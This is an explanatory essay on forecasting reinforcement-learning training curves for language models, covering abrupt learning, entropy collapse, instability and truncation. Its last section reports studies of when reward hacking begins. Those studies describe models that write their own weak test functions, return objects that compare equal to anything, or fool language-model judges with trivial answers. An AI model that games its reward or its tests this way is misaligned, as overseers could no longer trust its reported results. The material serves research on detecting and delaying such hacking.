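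The idea of two groups is realistic, but the example exaggerates the separation between them. According to *IsoCompute Playbook*, a study of how best to divide sampling compute, training makes the model more consistent on easy problems it can already solve, while on hard problems it extends the range the model can solve. The example's midpoints differ by a factor of 25. When Khatri and colleagues trained on mathematics and code together, the two midpoints were 2,896 and 1,675 GPU-hours, close enough that the rises overlap with no plateau between them.

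### Abrupt learning after hundreds of steps near zero

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, recorded real runs in which nearly all the improvement came after a long period with almost none. To test whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems that it never solves beforehand, they built DELTA, a benchmark of synthetic programming tasks. Its most unusual tasks come from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player designs a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text notation for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so that no model could have seen solutions in pre-training.

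In the main experiment, every puzzle required a factory that accepts a tape only if it contains a given sequence of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. There were 742 puzzles for training and 100 for testing. Before training, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters failed all 128 attempts at each test puzzle. Training with GRPO and a reward for passing all test cases did not improve the model, because every answer received zero reward.

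The researchers then changed the reward for about the first 100 steps to the fraction of test cases that the model's factory passed, which gave credit for partly correct answers. This reward soon stopped rising, and fewer than 1% of factories passed every test, but the full pass rate was no longer exactly zero. The researchers switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, and the full pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps. Then it climbed abruptly, and the trained model went on to solve the whole family of puzzles. At the paper's rate of about three days on 16 GPUs per 1,000 steps, the second plateau took roughly 500 GPU-hours. The learning rate was constant, so a learning-rate schedule explains neither the plateau nor the jump.

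Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, a word researchers first used for small networks that memorise their training examples and only much later begin to generalise. Here the jump is in the score on the training problems themselves, and they interpret it as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy.

A smooth process could produce the same shape. In the strategy model of Cheng and colleagues, progress is also very slow at first. With GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a model that climbs from 0.1% to 90% uses about 63% of its compute to reach 1%. If it starts at 0.01%, the climb takes three times as long, and 88% of the compute is used to reach 1%. This calculation is only a rough guide because it assumes a single training prompt, but it means that we cannot tell from the jump alone whether the model found something new or slowly amplified something rare.

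Scores from the plateau are almost useless for a forecast. An evaluation of 100 puzzles with four answers each would contain on average 0.4 successes at a pass rate of 0.1% and 0.04 at 0.01%. It would usually score zero in both cases, although the waiting times differ by a factor of three. Sigmoids with any asymptote could fit such data.

The plateau may also never end. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the same warm-up raised the share of test cases passed a little, but the full pass rate stayed at zero throughout. Here a developer's best early sign would have been whether any answer passed every test case, because an all-or-nothing reward can only reinforce answers that do.

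Sun and colleagues also tried to replace the warm-up with a curriculum, and this gave the clearest evidence that the order of data can decide more than the speed of learning. The model first trained on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families, and finally on the target family. The two intermediate families were about equally difficult. One asked the model to detect patterns in the tape, as the target puzzles do, and the model went on to master the target almost completely. The other asked it to read the colours as binary numbers and compare them with a threshold, and the final stage levelled off at a low score. A sigmoid fitted to that final stage would describe its plateau well and would blame the recipe for what one earlier choice of puzzles had caused. (The order of prompts can also affect when a model begins to exploit its reward.)

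Two other changes made the jump come earlier. When the researchers added up to three of the model's own recent successes on a puzzle to its new attempts, the climb after the jump was slower. When they showed the model which test cases it had failed and let it continue, training became less stable.

### Whether averaging over many tasks removes the problem

Those puzzles all depend on much the same trick, so it is no surprise that the model learned them together. A large training set contains thousands of different problems, and one can object that their separate jumps would blend into a smooth average. The mathematics supports this. Suppose that every problem jumps from never solved to always solved at its own amount of compute, T. The average score at compute C is then simply the share of problems with T below C. If log T has a logistic distribution, which resembles the familiar bell curve,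 that share is exactly

1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

which is the sigmoid with a starting score of 0 and a ceiling of 1. A perfectly smooth curve can therefore consist of nothing but jumps.

The long runs also support the objection. Khatri and colleagues trained on about 52,000 varied mathematics problems, and no sudden late rise made their forecasts inaccurate, even at 100,000 GPU-hours. This is better evidence about training on a broad set of problems with a stable recipe than any result on puzzles from one family.

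But a large set of problems gives a smooth curve only if pass rates on different problems jump at different times. Sun and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on 6,000 problems that asked for a program simulating bouncing balls. The problems came from six families, which differed in whether the container rotated or moved, whether there was gravity, and how many balls there were. The full pass rate on the whole mixture stayed near zero, then jumped to about 0.7 around step 200. All six families require code that handles collisions correctly, and the model could do little in any of them without it.

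A smooth average also hides the problems that have not jumped yet. The early part of the curve contains only the values of T that the run has already passed, and extending it assumes that the rest follow the same distribution, which they did not in the illustration with two halves. Sun and colleagues similarly argue that in large mixed collections, easier problems obscure the few really hard ones in the reported average, and the model sees each hard problem too rarely for a success to be repeated and reinforced. They recommend isolating the problems that the starting model never solves and tracking them separately.

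Even a small group of problems matters at the precision claimed for these forecasts. If 5% of the validation problems require a skill that the model learns only late in the run, the score rises by up to 0.05 when the model learns it. That is more than three times the rise left to forecast in the second half of the 100,000 GPU-hour run, assuming a starting score of 0.35.

Plotting separate curves takes almost no extra work, because the evaluation already records a result for every problem. A developer can group the validation problems by the starting model's pass rate, before looking at any later scores, and plot each group. If this grouping separated the two halves of the illustration, the late half would score only 2.5% after 8,000 GPU-hours, but that would be four times its score at 4,000. With 500 problems and 16 answers to each, the standard error at that score is about 0.2 percentage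 points, so the growth would be clear. The developer still could not estimate that group's ceiling, because the data would lie far below the midpoint of its curve, but would know that the plateau in the average did not mean the run had stopped improving.

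## Entropy collapse and instability

A curve can also flatten because the model has stopped using different approaches and its answers to a prompt have become nearly identical. Training then has few distinct answers to reinforce, and the score stays flat however much compute the developer adds. Researchers track this loss of variety with policy entropy.

### Policy entropy

At each position in an answer, the model gives every possible next token a probability p. The entropy at that position is

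H = −Σ p × log p

where the sum runs over all tokens and the logarithm is natural. If four tokens have a probability of 0.25 each, H is 1.39. If one has 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, H is 0.17, and if the model is certain, H is zero. Policy entropy is the average of H over the positions in a sample of answers. This average is often low even in a model that still explores, because grammar or arithmetic dictates many tokens. If nine positions in ten are certain and the tenth is an even choice between four tokens, the average is 0.14.

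Entropy collapse is a fall in the model's average token entropy to nearly zero, usually early in the run. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports it in all 11 base models trained without measures to prevent it. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the rise in the score. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%.

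### How success narrows the policy

An example shows why rewarding correct answers has this effect. Suppose a model answers a prompt with method A 60% of the time and method B 10% of the time, and both always work. The other 30% of its answers are wrong. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.7. Each correct answer has an advantage (its reward minus the mean) of +0.3, and each wrong one −0.7.

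Plain gradient ascent changes the logit of each option, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, by

η × p × advantage

where η is the learning rate. The logit of method A rises by 0.18η and that of method B by only 0.03η, because the model uses A six times as often. With η = 1, a single update moves A from 60% to 67.5% and wrong answers from 30% to 22.8%. Method B drops from 10% to 9.7% although it has never failed, and the entropy of the choice falls from 0.90 to 0.83. Further updates keep shrinking B, which the model might have needed for a harder problem.

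Cui and colleagues derive the general rule that, to a first approximation, one update changes entropy by −η times the covariance between log p and p × advantage. The covariance is positive, and entropy falls, when the answers that earn reward are already likely. A rare success can raise entropy, as the update in the example would have done if only method B had been correct. The derivation assumes that every option has its own adjustable logit, which is not true of a neural network. Even so, the measured covariance in a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters closely tracked the fall in entropy. The covariance stayed positive throughout training and was larger for easier prompts.

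Entropy collapse perpetuates itself. As the answers to a prompt become more alike, more groups are entirely correct or entirely wrong, which give GRPO no learning signal. The model also rarely produces a new method that the reward could reinforce.

The resulting plateau is easy to fit. A sigmoid passes exactly through the average gains at steps 200, 800 and 2,400, with a midpoint of about 58 steps and an asymptote only 6% above the final gain. Three points can't test the shape of a curve, but the asymptote would look very well determined because the run lasted about 40 times the fitted midpoint. It would still be the level at which the model's outputs lose their variety under this recipe, and a different recipe might take the same model further on the same problems.

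### Predicting the ceiling from entropy

Cui and colleagues propose to predict the score from entropy instead of compute:

R = −a × e^H + b

where a and b are constants fitted to the run. When entropy reaches zero, e^H equals 1, so the law implies a ceiling of b − a. For instance, if the score is 0.30 at an entropy of 0.5 and 0.38 at an entropy of 0.2, then a is about 0.19, b is about 0.61 and the ceiling is about 0.42.

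Two readings are enough here because the lower limit of entropy, zero, is known in advance. The ceiling of a sigmoid has to be estimated because it lies at infinite compute. The two formulas are compatible. If e^H − 1 shrinks with compute in proportion to 1 / (1 + (C / C_mid)^B), the entropy law becomes exactly the sigmoid, with ceiling A = b − a.

The 11 models came from four families and had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. Cui and colleagues trained them on mathematics or coding and report that the law fitted every run closely. For the Qwen2.5 models, they fitted it to the first 36 training steps and predicted the next 200. The root-mean-square error over all predicted steps was 0.9 percentage points for mathematics and 1.2 for code. For the final score, it was 0.5 for mathematics and 1.9 for code. The 7-billion-parameter model's curve was the same under three training algorithms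 but changed with the training data. The constants also varied smoothly with model size, so the researchers suggest estimating a large model's constants from those of smaller models.

The 200 predicted steps are about 5.6 times as many as the 36 fitted ones, a longer extrapolation than any of the sigmoid forecasts described earlier. But the law has no compute term. It predicts a score from entropy, so forecasting the score at step 200 requires the entropy at that step. The extrapolation is also probably shorter than it looks, because entropy falls fastest at the beginning and the early steps cover much of its range. Cui and colleagues limit the law to runs without entropy control and say that other models and training methods have shown different patterns.

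### Moving the plateau

If collapse causes the plateau, preventing it should raise the final score. Cui and colleagues tested this by restraining the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. In the first training step of the 7-billion-parameter model, the average token contributed 0.003, while the top 0.02% averaged 5.65. Their method, KL-Cov, penalises changes to the probabilities of such tokens. It affected 0.2% of tokens in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% in the 32-billion-parameter one.

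Compared with ordinary GRPO, KL-Cov raised the average score over seven mathematics benchmarks by 2.0 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger one. The larger model's score rose from 21.8% to 36.8% on AIME 2024 and from 16.2% to 30.8% on AIME 2025, but only from 84.2% to 84.6% on the easier MATH-500. Once entropy in the GRPO run had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times higher.

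An asymptote fitted to the GRPO run would therefore have been a poor estimate of what this model could learn from these problems. The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of exploration, because answers also grew longer under KL-Cov, and longer answers can raise scores on their own. Cui and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between the entropy level they maintained and the final score, so a developer can't rely on higher entropy to improve results.

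Another test, in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), varied how often a model learned from the same answers. The 7-billion-parameter model could already write long chains of reasoning. With one update per batch of answers, entropy declined gradually, and after 2,700 steps the model scored 69.2% on AIME 2024, 53.3% on AIME 2025 and 50.5% on LiveCodeBench. With two or four updates per batch, entropy fell to very low values within a few steps, and scores rose faster at first but soon stopped improving consistently and finished lower than with one update.

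In some of these runs, making more updates per batch also meant using less data for each update, so He and colleagues trained with equally small batches and made only one update on each. Entropy did not collapse, which suggests that reusing old answers was the main cause. They then returned to four updates per batch and added an entropy bonus, raising its weight whenever entropy was below 0.2 and lowering it otherwise. This prevented the collapse and improved the test scores, although entropy remained unstable.

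### Where entropy fails as a predictor

Khatri and colleagues found that entropy on held-out problems followed nearly the same path, step for step, in their runs with 768 and 2,048 answers per batch. The larger-batch run did much better on outside benchmarks at every stage, and its fitted asymptote on held-out problems was 0.645, against 0.610 for the smaller-batch run. If the constants a and b depended only on the model and its training data, runs with equal entropy would have had equal scores.

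The two studies aren't fully comparable. Khatri and colleagues started from a model already trained on worked solutions and used a different loss, while Cui and colleagues started from base models and measured entropy on training problems. The law could hold in Cui and colleagues' setting and still be useless for choosing a batch size.

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO and calculated rank correlations between its entropy and its benchmark scores. A correlation of −1 would mean that lower entropy always came with a higher score, as the law implies. The table shows the correlation of entropy with average accuracy over 64 answers per problem, and with the share of problems that the model solved at least once in those 64 answers.

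| Benchmark | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH500 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva Math | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

For average accuracy, only the coding test shows the strong negative correlation that the law predicts, even though the training problems were all mathematics. Weak correlations don't rule out the law, because if many of the measurements came from the plateau, where scores change mostly by chance, the ranks would show little trend even if the law were valid. On the mathematics tests, higher entropy tended to go with solving more problems at least once, as expected from a model that tries more approaches.

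Jin and colleagues also kept entropy close to its starting value during training, using the same kind of adaptive control as He and colleagues. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and passed that of an ordinary run, in which entropy had collapsed and accuracy had levelled off early. So a model can improve without its entropy falling. In another experiment, training on fewer problems lowered entropy, yet a model trained on about 600 problems performed about as well as one trained on 17,000.

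Together, these results support using entropy as a warning that a plateau may come from the training recipe, but not using it to predict the final score in a new setup.

### Too much entropy

Preventing entropy collapse can also push a model towards randomness. He and colleagues tested several fixed weights for an entropy bonus on a partly trained model. At a weight of 0.0001, entropy still fell towards zero. At 0.0005 and three higher weights, entropy eventually rose sharply and the model collapsed, sooner at the higher weights. Any fixed weight that worked would have had to lie between 0.0001 and 0.0005.

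The right weight also depends on the training problems. With a weight of 0.001 and all other settings identical, entropy declined steadily on one mathematics dataset and rose steadily on another. Changing the data during a run may therefore make a safe weight harmful.

Cui and colleagues found that clip-higher, a method that lets the probability of rare tokens rise further in each update, raised entropy and improved scores early in training. But the run gradually became unstable, and its scores levelled off and then declined. A fit to the early gains would have overestimated clip-higher's final advantage over ordinary GRPO, which was little more than a point in average score for the 32-billion-parameter model and 0.2 points for the smaller one.

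### Runs that leave the curve

The score in an unstable run can rise and then fall, which a sigmoid cannot represent. Published runs have failed in several ways besides the collapses at constant learning rates described earlier.

Khatri and colleagues link many of their training failures to truncation, where an answer reaches the length limit before it is finished. In runs with 768 answers per batch, training typically became unstable once 10% to 15% of answers were truncated, and performance did not recover without intervention. Truncation rose in both of the failures mentioned earlier, which occurred after about 3,500 GPU-hours with their basic recipe and about 6,000 with their version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe.

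The final recipe kept truncation below 5% for more than 90% of training on the 8-billion-parameter model. With 2,048 answers per batch, truncation sometimes approached 7% without harm, and for the larger Scout model it stayed below 2%. The researchers attribute the danger of truncation to the loss of usable answers, which shrinks the effective batch size. But at 15% truncation, a batch of 768 still has about 650 complete answers, and the final recipe trained successfully with batches of 512. The smaller batch is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and rising truncation may partly be a symptom of the model becoming unstable.

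A high truncation rate is not always a bad sign. He et al. began one run with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which cut off roughly 40% of the answers, but training accuracy still rose. Truncation was falling in that run, unlike in the GRPO run of Khatri et al., where it was rising.

This run also shows how truncation can distort the curve itself. If truncated answers count as wrong, then

training accuracy = share of answers completed × accuracy of completed answers

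Suppose the model completes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, for an overall accuracy of 30%. If shorter answers later let it complete 90%, and it gets 45% of those right, its overall accuracy rises to about 41%. He et al. saw this pattern in the first 100 steps, when overall accuracy rose while the accuracy of completed answers fell sharply. A curve fitted to those steps would mostly measure how fast the model learned to finish in time, and that source of improvement runs out once nearly every answer is complete.

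Other failures had different causes. When He and colleagues trained an early version of their 32-billion-parameter model on an existing problem collection that had worked well for smaller models, its AIME 2024 score improved slightly, then dropped sharply after 300 steps and returned to its starting level. The score did not drop this way when they used their own collection with the same settings. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, several runs using a loss called GSPO diverged midway, with sudden falls in performance, and the team could not find a programming error that explained it.

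### Judging forecasts by the runs that survive

These failures affect how much confidence the successful forecasts deserve, because Khatri and colleagues extended only the variants that were stable in short runs. The accurate forecasts therefore come largely from those variants.

If a team tries 20 recipes, 8 stay stable, and the fitted curves predict all 8 final scores to within 0.02, then the forecasts succeed for every stable recipe but for only 40% of the recipes tried. A developer's success rate would be closer to 100% with a well-tested recipe and closer to 40% with a new loss function or dataset. Khatri and colleagues explicitly limit their claim of predictability to stable, scalable recipes.

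It is hard to know in advance which recipes those are. At 3,000 GPU-hours, the basic recipe would have counted as stable. Changing its clipping threshold extended training to about 5,000 GPU-hours, computing the final layer at higher precision to about 6,000, and switching to the CISPO loss to about 7,000. Each variant would have passed a test that ended slightly earlier. The 100,000 GPU-hour run is strong evidence that the combined recipe doesn't merely postpone the failure, but it tested only that recipe, on one model and one set of problems.

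Leaving out the unstable part of a run before fitting has a similar effect. The curve fitted to the remaining scores may have a good asymptote even if the recipe would collapse long before approaching it. A fairer test would choose the recipes in advance, record a forecast for each at the end of the fitting window along with whether it looks stable, and then continue every run, so that collapses count as forecasting errors.

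### What to log beside the fit

A developer can record most of the useful signals from answers that training or evaluation already produces. Some of these signals have more evidence behind them than others.

| Signal | What studies have shown it to predict |
|---|---|
| Policy entropy on a fixed set of prompts | Final scores of Qwen2.5 base models trained without entropy control, as Cui and colleagues found; not the difference between batch sizes |
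| Share of truncated answers | Instability when it reached 10–15% with 768 answers per batch, as Khatri and colleagues found; the amount of warning is unknown |
| Accuracy of completed answers | No later score; He and colleagues used it to separate better answers from shorter ones |
| Share of prompts with both correct and wrong answers | No tested forecast; GRPO has less to learn from as it falls |

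The gap between training reward and held-out score is also worth plotting. When Jin and colleagues increased the number of updates per batch, the training reward rose, but average accuracy on the mathematics tests improved by less than one point, and the number of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell. A sigmoid fitted to the training reward would have overstated the benefit of the extra updates.

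For all these signals, the direction of change matters at least as much as the level. If truncation is still climbing at the end of the fitting window, or entropy has begun to rise quickly, the developer has a reason to distrust the forecast even if the sigmoid fits every point so far. Regular checkpoints can limit the training lost when a run becomes unstable. In Khatri and colleagues' GSPO runs, restarting from a stable checkpoint restored stability on the 8-billion-parameter model, but on Scout the instability returned after repeated restarts.

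## Experiments that record when reward hacking begins

A successful exploit earns full reward, so a developer can't tell from the score alone when reward hacking began. To study the timing, researchers train models in environments with known loopholes. They check each rollout with tests or rules that don't affect the reward, and plot the share of rollouts that exploit a loophole against the training step.

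### Onset varies between identical runs

The largest collection of such records comes from Deng and colleagues, who made 325 runs with two Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The runs cover 33 recipes and more than 19 million rollouts, and took about 9,000 GPU-hours. In 20 runs, the loophole rewarded the hard-coded grid program described earlier. In the other 305, the model is given a LeetCode programming problem and told that a function called run_tests(), which it isn't shown, will evaluate its solution. If the model writes its own run_tests(), the training program runs the model's version, so a function that checks almost nothing can earn full reward.

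In these runs, a rollout counts as a hack if the model's own run_tests() passes while the code fails the real tests. It also counts if run_tests() is too weak to be a fair test, so the hack rate includes some rollouts whose code is correct. Deng and colleagues define the onset, t50, as the point when the hack rate reaches 50% of rollouts.

Runs of the same recipe with different random seeds can reach t50 at very different steps. Deng and colleagues repeatedly split ten runs of a recipe into two groups of five and compared the groups' median onsets. The medians differed by 27% on average, excluding one recipe where the difference was exactly zero. If onsets within a recipe follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is roughly 45% of the typical onset. For a recipe with a typical onset at step 100, about one run in six would then reach t50 before step 55. A single pilot run that shows no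 reward hacking for 100 steps is therefore weak evidence that the next run will do the same.

### How a rare exploit becomes common

How soon reward hacking begins depends partly on how often the model already produces the exploit. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a blog post from a company that offers hosted model training, isolates this factor with a planted exploit. The researchers asked a Llama model with 1 billion parameters for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. They did a separate run of 100 steps for each word. The table also gives the average number of answers containing the word in a first batch of 128.

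| Rewarded word | Share of answers before training | Expected answers per batch | Steps until half of answers contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 2.0 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 |

If each step multiplied the odds of using a word by a constant factor, the times for "midnight" and "forgotten" would put "copper" at about step 25, but it took until step 45. A likely reason is that about two-thirds of the first batches would contain no "copper", and training can't reinforce a word the model hasn't used. Prime Intellect calls this early period a search phase and concludes that rarity delays exploits but doesn't prevent them. However, the words also differ in how well they fit a forest story, and the post gives only one time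 per word. If seeds vary as much as in Deng and colleagues' runs, the smaller differences in the table may be chance.

An exploit also has to get past the verifier. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = N × p × FPR

Here N is the number of answers per training step, p is the share of answers in which the starting model produces the exploit, and FPR (false-positive rate) is the share of those that the verifier wrongly accepts. Exposure is the number of rewarded exploits expected in each of the first steps. For example, if there are 256 answers per step, 2% contain the exploit, and the verifier accepts 60% of those, exposure is about 3.1.

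In this study, a language model judged each answer to a mathematics problem by comparing it with a stored solution. Such judges sometimes accept answers consisting only of an opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against seven judges for 300 steps. They dated an exploit's onset to the first evaluation at which its rate was at least 5 percentage points above the starting level, provided the next evaluation confirmed the increase.

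Exploitation began in 12 of the 36 main runs, and each time the first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The time to onset was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, so halving the exposure roughly doubled the wait. The proposed explanation is that an exploit takes hold after a roughly fixed number of rewards. The exploits had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times before onset.

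The study then tested its predictions on ten new runs. The researchers recorded beforehand which exploit they expected first and a 90% window for its onset. They named the right exploit in nine runs, and all nine onsets fell inside their windows. But in the six of these runs that started from newly fine-tuned models, onset came at only 62% to 73% of the predicted step, so a developer who planned to stop shortly before the predicted step would have stopped too late. This method differs from extending a curve because it uses measurements of the starting model and the judge, and no data from the run itself.

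Deng and colleagues found that a starting model with a higher hacking rate can take substantially longer to reach t50 than one with a lower rate. This is consistent with the results on exposure, because Lyu and colleagues mostly kept the recipe the same. When they switched to easier problems, exploits with exposures of up to 9.4 never took hold, although an exposure of 1.92 had been enough in one case on hard problems. The starting rate is informative when everything else in the recipe is the same, which is rarely the case.

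### How the recipe changes the onset

Problem difficulty matters because GRPO weights each answer relative to the others for the same problem. If an exploit is the only accepted answer among eight, it gets a weight of about +2.65. If six of the eight are accepted, each gets about +0.58. Hard problems produce few correct answers, so an accepted exploit tends to get a large weight. In 7 of 12 pairs of runs by Lyu and colleagues that differed only in difficulty, an exploit took hold on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and no pair showed the reverse.

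Prime Intellect found that very easy tasks can also speed up hacking. In its second set of experiments, the model had to follow formatting rules, such as a limit on words per sentence, and earned a hidden bonus for using the word "silver".

| Reward for following the rules | Steps until half of answers contain "silver" |
|---|---|
| Only for passing every rule, which the model almost never did | 38 |
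| For the easiest rule alone, which it always passed | 47 |
| For passing any one rule, which it always did | 51 |
| Average over all rules | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | 77 |

Hacking began latest when the model could still improve steadily at the stated task. Easy problems had a different effect in the judge study because the rewards combine differently. An exploit that fools a judge earns only what a correct answer earns, so it has no advantage once most answers are correct, and easy problems therefore protect against it. The bonus for "silver" is added to the task reward, so even a perfect answer to an easy problem can earn more by including the word.

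Prime Intellect's models began to use "silver" earlier when the prompt told them not to write about metals or metallic colours. The 1-billion-parameter model started at step 41 instead of step 64, and a 3-billion-parameter model started at step 53 instead of step 66. The company suggests that mentioning metals made the word more likely, even though the instruction was to avoid them. This explanation is plausible but rests on very few runs.

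In Deng and colleagues' experiments, more rollouts per prompt could make hacking start earlier. If the model hacks a problem 0.1% of the time, the chance of at least one hack is 1.6% with 16 rollouts and 6.2% with 64. However, t50 is measured in steps, and a step with 64 rollouts per prompt generates four times as many answers as one with 16. If hacking started in half as many steps with 64, it would still have taken twice as many rollouts, so it could start later in terms of compute, the measure used in performance fits.

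Reward hacking also began earlier when training started with easy problems, a common curriculum, than with many other problem orders. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard problems then come late in the run, and correct answers to them are rarer and so compete less with hacks.

### Simulating the onset before training

Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack, to predict t50 for a recipe without running it. For every training problem, it stores the probabilities that the model's answer is correct, a hack, or another kind of failure. At each simulated step, it takes the problems the recipe would use next and draws a set of outcomes for each. It weights these outcomes as GRPO does and updates the probabilities for all problems.

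The update works on log-odds. Let Δ be the amount by which training has changed the log-odds of a hack, compared with another kind of failure, on one problem. Leaving out momentum, the rule is

Δ(next step) = (1 + η × a) × Δ + η × b

where η is the learning rate. The term a strengthens or weakens a tendency that training has already created, and b adds a new one. Both depend on the outcomes in the current batch, including those on other problems, so a rewarded hack on one problem can make hacks more likely elsewhere. In the hard-coding environment, the problem with the strongest effect on others was the grid-colouring exercise.

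The researchers fitted these effects to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same recipe. They then simulated the 4-billion-parameter model 100 times under each of eight recipes, which varied the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts. To judge the predictions, they tested them against five real runs of each recipe and used another five as a competing forecast.

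| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Loss for the 20th percentile of onset | 0.079 | 0.083 |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

A simulation can have a lower error than real runs of the same recipe because the median of five real runs is noisy, while 100 simulated runs add little noise of their own. The averages also include a recipe with a lower learning rate, for which both methods have an error of exactly zero. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is still lower, at 12.9% compared with 26.9% for the real runs. The recipe's zero errors may arise because Deng and colleagues set t50 to the last step when a run never reaches it. If none of the recipe's real or simulated runs reached it, every onset would be the same.

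That advantage nearly disappears at the 20th percentile, the step by which a fifth of runs have begun to hack, and SimHack did worse there on three of the seven remaining recipes. This percentile is more useful than the median to a developer looking for a safe stopping point.

Once fitted, SimHack takes little compute. Its ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, and a single run of the larger model takes about 49. But it also needs the larger model's starting probabilities, which the researchers estimated from 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems. That is about a million answers, as many as the larger model generates in 20 average-length runs at the standard batch size. A developer could sample fewer answers but would risk missing rare hacks. Even with 1,024 answers to a problem, an exploit with a probability of 0.1% fails to appear 36% of the time.

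Deng and colleagues then used SimHack to choose the order of the training problems. They designed several orders intended to delay hacking, picked the four that looked most promising in simulation, and trained the larger model on them. On average, hacking began 96.6% later than with four ordinary orders. The share of correct answers without hacking, measured before onset, was also 4.7% higher in relative terms. Some of that gain may come from the model having more steps to learn before hacking took over.

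These runs confirm that reordering the same problems can delay hacking substantially. They are weaker evidence that the simulator helped find the orders that do this, because the researchers didn't also train on orders it ranked low. Across the eight orders, predicted and actual onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79. If all four selected orders had later onsets than all four ordinary ones, a simulator that could distinguish the two groups but ranked at random within each would have an average correlation of 0.76.

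### A probe that rises before the hacking

SimHack makes its forecast before a run starts, whereas Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, look for a warning during the run, while hacking is still rare. They trained open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on competitive programming problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete suite that a model could exploit in three known ways, one of which was to return an object that evaluates as equal to anything it is compared with. A program counted as a hack if it passed at least 80% of these tests but less than 10% of a complete suite.

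At each checkpoint, the researchers show the model a fixed set of such hacks. They ask it whether each program solves the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Two other language models grade the replies from 0 to 5. The probe score is the share of hacks for which all three replies get at least 4. It measures whether the model can recognise a hack and explain how it works, without requiring the model to write one.

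Using a threshold of 0.25 for each ability, Beigi and colleagues found that judging correctness emerged around step 27, predicting the tests' verdict around step 47, and explaining the exploit around step 103. Sustained hacking, defined as a hack rate of at least 25% at two consecutive evaluations, began around step 164. It was more than 60 steps away when the probe score was 0.15, about 40 steps away at 0.35, and about 20 at 0.55.

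To test whether the probe adds information beyond the current hack rate, the researchers grouped 200 pre-onset checkpoints by both measures. The table gives each group's average hack rate 20 steps later.

| Current hack rate | Low probe score | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| Intermediate | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

Checkpoints with little hacking but a high probe score later hacked more (37%) than checkpoints that already had hack rates of 15–30% but a low probe score (25%). A developer watching only the hack rate would have expected the opposite. Checkpoints that were already hacking and also had high probe scores ended with the highest hack rates, so the hack rate is still useful alongside the probe score.

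The comparison holds the current hack rate constant but not the training step. Probe scores rise during training, so among checkpoints with little hacking, those with high scores probably come from later in their runs, when onset is closer. This could explain some of the probe's apparent predictive power. The waiting times also describe only the runs the researchers used to calculate them. A stricter test would fix the thresholds and apply them to new runs with a different exploit.

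A related experiment shows that a model's history can affect how soon hacking starts more than its current hack rate does. The researchers switched the reward of a 14-billion-parameter model that was hacking 40% of the time to the complete test suite. The hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the probe score barely changed. After 80 steps, they restored the faulty tests. Sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. If a developer repairs a verifier and later introduces a similar flaw, hacking may therefore start sooner than it did the first time.

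### The shape of the rise

Each study dates onset by its own rule, which makes their step counts hard to compare.

| Study | Rule for onset | Recorded onset |
|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | 5 points above the start, at two evaluations in a row | Within 300 steps in 12 of 36 main runs |
| Beigi and colleagues | 25% of rollouts, at two evaluations in a row | About step 164 |
| Deng and colleagues | 50% of rollouts | Varies with recipe and seed |
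| Prime Intellect | 50% of answers | Steps 11 to 77 for most rewards tested |

The choice of threshold matters little if hacking spreads quickly. In Prime Intellect's runs, the share of answers containing "silver" stayed near zero, then rose to about a half in roughly 20 steps. According to the post, the variance of the hidden reward peaks within two steps of this point. The peak gives no extra warning, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is always largest when both results are equally likely. In the runs of Beigi and colleagues, the hack rate rose more slowly and levelled off lower, near 65%. It was 25% at about step 164 and 40% at step 180, so the 50% rule would put onset more than 16 steps later than a 25% threshold would.

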